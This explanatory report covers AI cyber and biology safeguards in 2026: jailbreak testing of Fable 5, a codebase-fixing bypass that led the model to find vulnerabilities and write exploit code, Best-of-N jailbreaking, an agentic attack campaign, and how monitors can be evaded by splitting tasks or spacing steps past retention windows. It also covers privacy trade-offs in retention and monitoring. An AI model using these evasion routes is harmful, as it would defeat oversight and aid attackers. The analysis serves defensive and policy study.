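Before the launch, outside testers in Anthropic's bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's cyber safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Assuming testers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate as high as one about every 330 hours.

Time is also a crude measure of effort, because testers differ in skill. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It later made progress towards one for Fable 5 in a brief first round of testing. Other outside organisations found none that worked on long agentic tasks. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely. Its stated goal is to make them slow and expensive enough to find that it can detect an attack before anyone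 uses it on a large scale.

Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Some requests used jailbreak methods drawn from 30 publicly known ones. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Anthropic separately tested Fable 5 on offensive cyber tasks without trying to evade the safeguards, and the classifiers kept it from making any progress.

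A filter that blocked every question about security would achieve these last two results too, so they show that the filter covers the subject, but not much about whether it can distinguish attackers from defenders. The bug bounty is stronger evidence of robustness because its participants were trying to get past the filter, though a broad filter has an advantage there too. In an automated test like the one described for Opus 5 in the previous section, Fable 5 resisted attacks better than the company's earlier public models. Most of the tasks in that test were simple, and some only required encrypting files on a remote server.

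### The suspension in June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to stop foreigners from using them. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

The order concerned the cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the filter. Their method led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws.

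Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly all releases by every major developer, because every company's safeguards have similar weaknesses. It later reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, which would mean the bypass gave attackers nothing new.

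This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the company says the government's letter did not give specific details of the security concern. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has tested the safeguards from before and after the order, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agree that both versions are extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Closing one narrow gap, which Anthropic said was not dangerous, therefore made the model worse for ordinary programmers. A developer that responded to every reported bypass this way would gradually block more legitimate work.

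Partly to avoid this, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends heavily on what attackers could already do without the jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have received a high rating, but it would now get a 0 because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

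### Which blocks Anthropic later removed

Claude Opus 5, released in July, has narrower cyber restrictions than Fable 5 had at launch, because its filter allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code.

On 7 August, Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It added detailed exemptions for harmless uses to the classifier's constitution, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 could then answer most everyday questions about health and education and give clinicians more help. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

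Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and could search for software vulnerabilities. Its filter still sent requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and vulnerability searches in compiled programs to Opus models. Anthropic expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. According to its system card, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor. The filter produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but was still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

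Both percentages reflect changes to Anthropic's rules as well as to its classifiers, so neither measures how much more accurate the classifiers became. The new rules permit some requests that the classifiers were previously right to block, such as searches for complex vulnerabilities. If 40 of every 100 interventions had been for such searches, permitting them would have removed those 40 without any improvement in the classifiers. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would need to run the old and new classifiers on the same requests, all labelled under the new rules.

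The change also makes missed attacks harder to compare. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, as with Fable 5 and Opus 5, but "critical" is only the highest of five levels on its draft scale. Getting the model to search source code for vulnerabilities would also no longer count as a failure, since any user may now ask for this.

### Verified users

As Schwarz's account of labels implies, the text of a request often cannot show whether work in the high-risk category is legitimate. Verification supplies some of the missing context because the company checks each user's identity and work before they send any requests.

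Anthropic's first scheme had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), the company also gave defenders more access to Mythos 5 through partner companies. In October it divided the scheme into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

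| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
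| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer | None |

The tiers apply to the Mythos models from version 5.1 and to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and their successors. An internal team that applies for Red Team Access has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of its skills, such as professional certificates or a redacted report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

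Every tier still forbids some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Most items on this list are harmful results, whereas the rules for Fable 5 also listed techniques, such as developing malware or evading security software. A professional attack team needs some of those techniques to imitate a real attacker, and Red Team Access permits the development of offensive tools. Anthropic presents the new list as incomplete, so readers can't tell from it exactly which techniques became available.

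Verification moves some of the errors from the classifier to the application process. An honest researcher may lack the right documents, and Anthropic may turn down organisations for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as the legal environment in their country or the risk of a government forcing them to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Approved users may still have permitted work blocked, and approval for a company's own systems does not cover work for its clients.

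A verified account is also more valuable to steal. Anthropic therefore requires stronger security in the higher tiers, including company-controlled devices and background checks. It also requires most participants to let it store their data for monitoring. These measures reduce the risk from outsiders, but an approved employee could still attack a system without permission. The filter would be unlikely to detect this, because the requests would look like approved work.

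Life scientists have a separate programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It gives approved professionals a version of Mythos 5.1 or 5.2 with looser biology safeguards, while the other safeguards stay in place. An Opus model answers research questions from public users of Fable 5.1.

OpenAI also gives some defenders special access. AppSec Santa lists a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber and an OpenAI announcement on the subject from 14 April, two days before Anthropic released Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can slow, pause or stop a task while its safety checks run, so a false alarm may delay or end the user's task. With Fable 5, a false alarm usually means that the user gets an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2 lists a separate "GPT-6 Cyber", which suggests that OpenAI, too, now keeps its strongest cyber capabilities apart from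 the model it offers to the public.

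## Privacy: what must be read and what must be stored

Someone usually has to read a flagged conversation to tell whether the flag was a false alarm, and that requires a stored copy. Many businesses have contracts that forbid storing one. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. Some monitors can work under such a contract because they only need a machine to score the text. Others also need the text to be stored, or need a person to read it.

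### Scoring without storing

A probe computes its score from activations that the model produces anyway and then discards, so after the reply the system can delete everything except that one number. The score takes up 4 bytes, while the text of an average exchange in Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai traffic (19,900 tokens) takes up about 80 kilobytes, at about four bytes per token.

In a cascade, a larger classifier also reads the exchanges that the probe escalates, but neither has to keep the text after deciding, so this monitoring can continue under a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's real-time classifiers check all traffic, including traffic from ZDR customers. The classifiers can also consider earlier turns, because the customer's program usually sends them with each request. OpenAI offers a feature that stores conversations on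 its servers but lists it as ineligible for ZDR. Customers who want nothing stored have to send the history themselves, and a monitor can read all of it.

Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. Anthropic reserves the right to store text from its programming agent Claude Code under ZDR where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, because the law requires the company to report such material. OpenAI's prompt caching, which is meant to increase speed, can also leave encrypted intermediate results on its machines for up to 24 hours. A second-stage classifier that cached conversations between turns would leave similar records.

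### What a stored score reveals

A provider that deletes the text of a conversation may still keep the results of its misuse checks. OpenAI's default abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts, replies and metadata derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Zero data retention (ZDR) removes the customer's content from these logs, but OpenAI can apparently still keep the classifier outputs.

A score can be sensitive by itself. The kitchen assistant's nut probe gives a high score only when someone at the table has an allergy, so storing just a high score and the account name still records information about a guest's health. Similarly, a series of biology flags from one department of a drug company could suggest what the department is working on, especially if each flag has a date and a category.

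Flags also cast suspicion on harmless users. In the previous section's example, a flag raises the chance that an exchange is harmful from 0.001% to 1.8%, so about 98% of the flags are wrong. If the provider has deleted the text of the flagged exchanges, it can't find out which ones.

### Why scores are not enough to connect requests

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A monitor needs some record of the first conversation to connect the two.

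The smallest possible record would be a score for each request. If the requests were independent evidence about the user's goal, the provider could combine them by multiplying:

odds after *n* requests = starting odds · *r*₁ · *r*₂ · … · *r*ₙ

Here *r*ᵢ is how many times more likely an attacker is than a harmless user to send request *i*. If the starting odds that a user is an attacker are 1 to 100,000 and *r* = 2 for every request, the probability that the user is an attacker is about 1% after 10 requests and 91% after 20.

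Requests from one person are not independent, though. A security engineer may ask such questions all day, and after 20 of them the formula would rate the engineer as a probable attacker. The formula also fails when an attacker divides a task into harmless-looking steps, because *r* is then close to 1 for each step, and so is the product. The evidence is in how the steps are related, such as two questions about the same company's network. A score does not preserve that connection, so the monitor needs the text or a summary of it, and an accurate summary of a confidential conversation is also confidential.

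### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it introduced a rule that it would keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forrester, an analyst firm that advises large companies, pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had negotiated. Those customers could not opt out, though their agreements still applied to other Claude models. Little changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

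The rule covers only models that Anthropic designates as Covered Models. The most recent designations were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. No Opus model is on the list, although in October Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its most capable cyber model yet.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes two kinds of attack that a provider can miss if it checks requests one at a time. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

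1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The other kind is a campaign, such as espionage or data extortion, that becomes visible only when classifiers analyse many requests together.

Best-of-N jailbreaking is a weak reason to store every conversation. An attacker who fails 99 times for each success leaves a long series of blocks and refusals, which the provider could count without keeping any text. Campaigns are a stronger reason because their individual requests may never trigger a block. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

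Anthropic has also found attackers using credentials stolen from its business customers. Each request made with a stolen key can look ordinary on its own, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out. The time, number and origin of the requests might expose some thefts without any stored text, but not those in which the thief imitates the owner's habits.

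According to the same article, Anthropic argues for storing data for a meaningful period but doesn't argue for 30 days in particular. An attacker who waited 31 days between steps would never have two steps in storage at once. The rule can't stop such an attacker, but a six-step task, the average length in the tests by Kothamasu and colleagues, would take at least 155 days. A longer storage period would slow attackers further but expose more harmless text.

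### Who can read the stored text, and for how long

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example when an automated system flags a conversation. Each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive records of access. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. It planned to use the data to find and reduce false positives, which is hard without examples of harmless conversations that the classifiers flagged.

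Anthropic's systems automatically delete the text after 30 days unless they have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The help pages give no time limit for flagged text, but *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) reports a limit of two years. Forrester adds that Anthropic published a white paper on its controls, which covers when it keeps data for more than 30 days.

The exception for flagged text mostly affects harmless users. Suppose a company sends a million exchanges a month and the safety systems flag 0.05% of them. If Anthropic kept each flagged exchange for two years, it would eventually hold about 12,000. If 98% of the flags were false, nearly 11,800 of these would be harmless, and approved reviewers could read them long after Anthropic had deleted the unflagged text. The actual number depends on which flags lead to longer storage, and a classifier with a wide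 safety margin could increase it considerably.

### Objections from business customers

Anthropic expected the retention rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule, but called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

Some businesses could not use the new models at all. Many have rules about who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts if it trusts another firm with its data. Willing also describes reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy.

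Ashish Nagar, who runs the customer-service AI company LevelAI, told Willing that companies have very little control over how public model providers use and store their data. He recommended purpose-built models instead. He has a commercial interest in this advice because his company sells AI to businesses. Still, a business that runs its own model would avoid the problem, though the provider would no longer be able to monitor how the model is used.

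Forrester raised the possibility of government access to the data, noting that the 30 days matched a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release. This is weak evidence, because the order concerns access to models, not to customers' conversations. A better reason for concern is that Anthropic's rules allow it to keep data longer when the law requires it.

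Help Net Security concludes that customers objected to who does the reviewing, not to review itself. Banks already monitor their own staff, and Anthropic says its customers wanted help extending that monitoring to AI agents. But Anthropic based this view on conversations with more than 100 large companies that had chosen to work with it. The employees, clients and patients whose information appears in the reviewed conversations may have different concerns.

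### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that moves the stored text to the customer's own cloud account. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic later extended this arrangement to Fable 5.2, but only for a limited time and for customers' own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse.

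The temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with the August risk report, because Anthropic waived retention for some customers just after calling it essential and before the replacement was ready. Anthropic may consider established companies a lower risk, but attackers can steal their credentials too. According to Anthropic, exempt organisations could also use its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals without retention. They could then have looser cyber filters and no stored records for Anthropic to check.

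By late November, EFS put the customer's prompts and the model's replies into cloud storage that the customer controlled, and neither Anthropic nor the cloud company kept a copy after the transfer. The customer held the encryption keys and decided who had access. Software then searched across the stored requests for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. If it found a suspicious pattern, it created a report called a Safety Case, which contained no prompts or replies. The customer's security team could match the case with the stored text and decide what to do.

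Metz reports for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that customers still have to keep the text for 30 days. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which carries out occasional 15-minute scans. Fifteen minutes is presumably how long a scan takes, because a scan that covered only 15 minutes of traffic could not connect requests from different days. Anthropic has said that the software analyses a rolling window of traffic, but Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not said how long the window was. Anthropic receives an alert when the software finds a problem, but cannot open the related text.

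EFS has been in public beta, available to some customers, since the week of 23 November 2026. It works on Anthropic's platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Businesses without EFS or a temporary exemption are still subject to the original 30-day rule.

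*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that EFS offers the same privacy as zero data retention (ZDR). That is roughly true of Anthropic's own access. But EFS requires a copy to be kept for 30 days in the customer's storage, where an intruder could steal it, whereas ordinary ZDR doesn't require any copy to exist after the reply.

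Moving the text also gives the customer more work. Storage should not cost much, since a million exchanges of average length would take up about 80 gigabytes. Jon Turow, who is responsible for the safeguards on Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the storage fees would be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud storage. Reviewing the cases could cost more. If the software raised one case per 10,000 exchanges and each case took half an hour to investigate, a customer with a million exchanges a month would need 50 hours of staff time each month.

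This arrangement should work best when the customer is a victim, for example because someone has stolen its credentials or an agent has exceeded its instructions. The customer then has a good reason to investigate and the text it needs to do so. If the customer is misusing the model, Anthropic has an alert but no text to check it against. Attacks spread across several customers may also be harder to detect, because each customer's storage would contain only part of the evidence.

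Anthropic also does not use text stored under EFS to train models or classifiers, so it can't correct a false positive by adding that conversation to the training data. It has acknowledged that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. With fully automated review, only the customer's staff can do this, and Anthropic learns what they find only if they share it.

### OpenAI's rules and Google's role

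OpenAI's default for business customers who use its API resembles Anthropic's rule. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. The main difference in June was that approved customers could still choose zero retention for OpenAI's most advanced models.

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which analyses related interactions together. The company said its existing checks under zero data retention evaluated each interaction separately and could miss repeated attempts to get past safeguards or activity coordinated across accounts. Under the new system, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed the system as an option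 for approved customers.

OpenAI can also make certain models ineligible for ZDR for certain customers, after telling them in writing. It then uses either Private Retention or Safety Retention instead. The table compares these two arrangements with the options for customers who keep the text themselves.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Can the provider's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Covered Models | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | Yes, but only approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
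| Anthropic's EFS, with customer storage and fully automated review | In the customer's cloud storage | No |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In storage that the customer controls | No, unless the customer shares it |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | With OpenAI, in encrypted form | No, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, but only content that its classifiers flag | Yes |

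OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. This partly solves the problem of a customer who is also the attacker, because OpenAI can start storing and reading flagged text once it becomes suspicious, but it can't recover earlier text.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without storing some information. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic announced EFS a week later, which brought its approach much closer to OpenAI's.

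The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. A customer who appeals can share the relevant text with OpenAI, but may be unable to if the text is confidential. A bank, for example, might have to accept a wrong decision or disclose a client's affairs.

Google hosts Claude for some customers. To use the Covered Models, these customers normally have to turn on data retention in Google's cloud, and the retained text stays there. To use the Cyber Verification Program through Google's agent platform, they also have to accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

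### How much privacy each kind of monitoring costs

The two kinds of monitoring need very different amounts of stored text. The table uses rates from Anthropic's trial on production traffic, where the probe escalated 5.5% of requests and the full system flagged 0.05%.

| What the provider or customer stores | Exchanges stored per million |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 0 |
| Text of flagged exchanges | 500 |
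| Text of everything the probe escalates | 55,000 |
| All text for a limited time | 1,000,000 |

A conversation-level probe can block replies without storing anything. Keeping the 500 flagged exchanges would help the provider correct mistakes. The other 999,500 are useful mainly for cross-request monitoring, so most of the privacy loss from storage comes from that monitoring.

Storing only suspicious text would keep less user data but miss many tasks divided into harmless-looking steps. The guard models in Kothamasu and colleagues' study labelled about 97% of steps harmless. If each step had an independent 3% chance of being stored, a system would have at least two steps of a six-step task only about 1.2% of the time. OpenAI's Private Retention can keep a sample of requests as well as flagged content. A random 10% sample would contain at least two of the six steps about 11% of the time. Such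 a sample would be far more useful for estimating error rates, which doesn't require several requests from the same user.

Probes reduce privacy further when their flags lead to storage or human review. A probe that only blocks a reply does not expose the text to anyone, but if the provider keeps flagged conversations and lets staff read them, a false alarm can expose a user's text. The loss of privacy depends on the number of false alarms and what the provider does with them, not on whether the monitor processes one message or the whole conversation. A conversation-level monitor with fewer false alarms could therefore be better for privacy than a per-prompt filter, even though it processes more text.

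OpenAI is testing a stricter form of privacy, in which it can't read the text even while the model is processing it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of customers began a pilot in November. The system keeps prompts and replies encrypted and processes them in isolated hardware. A probe could in principle run on that hardware too and send out only a flag. Cross-request monitoring would be harder, since the hardware would also need access to encrypted records of earlier conversations.
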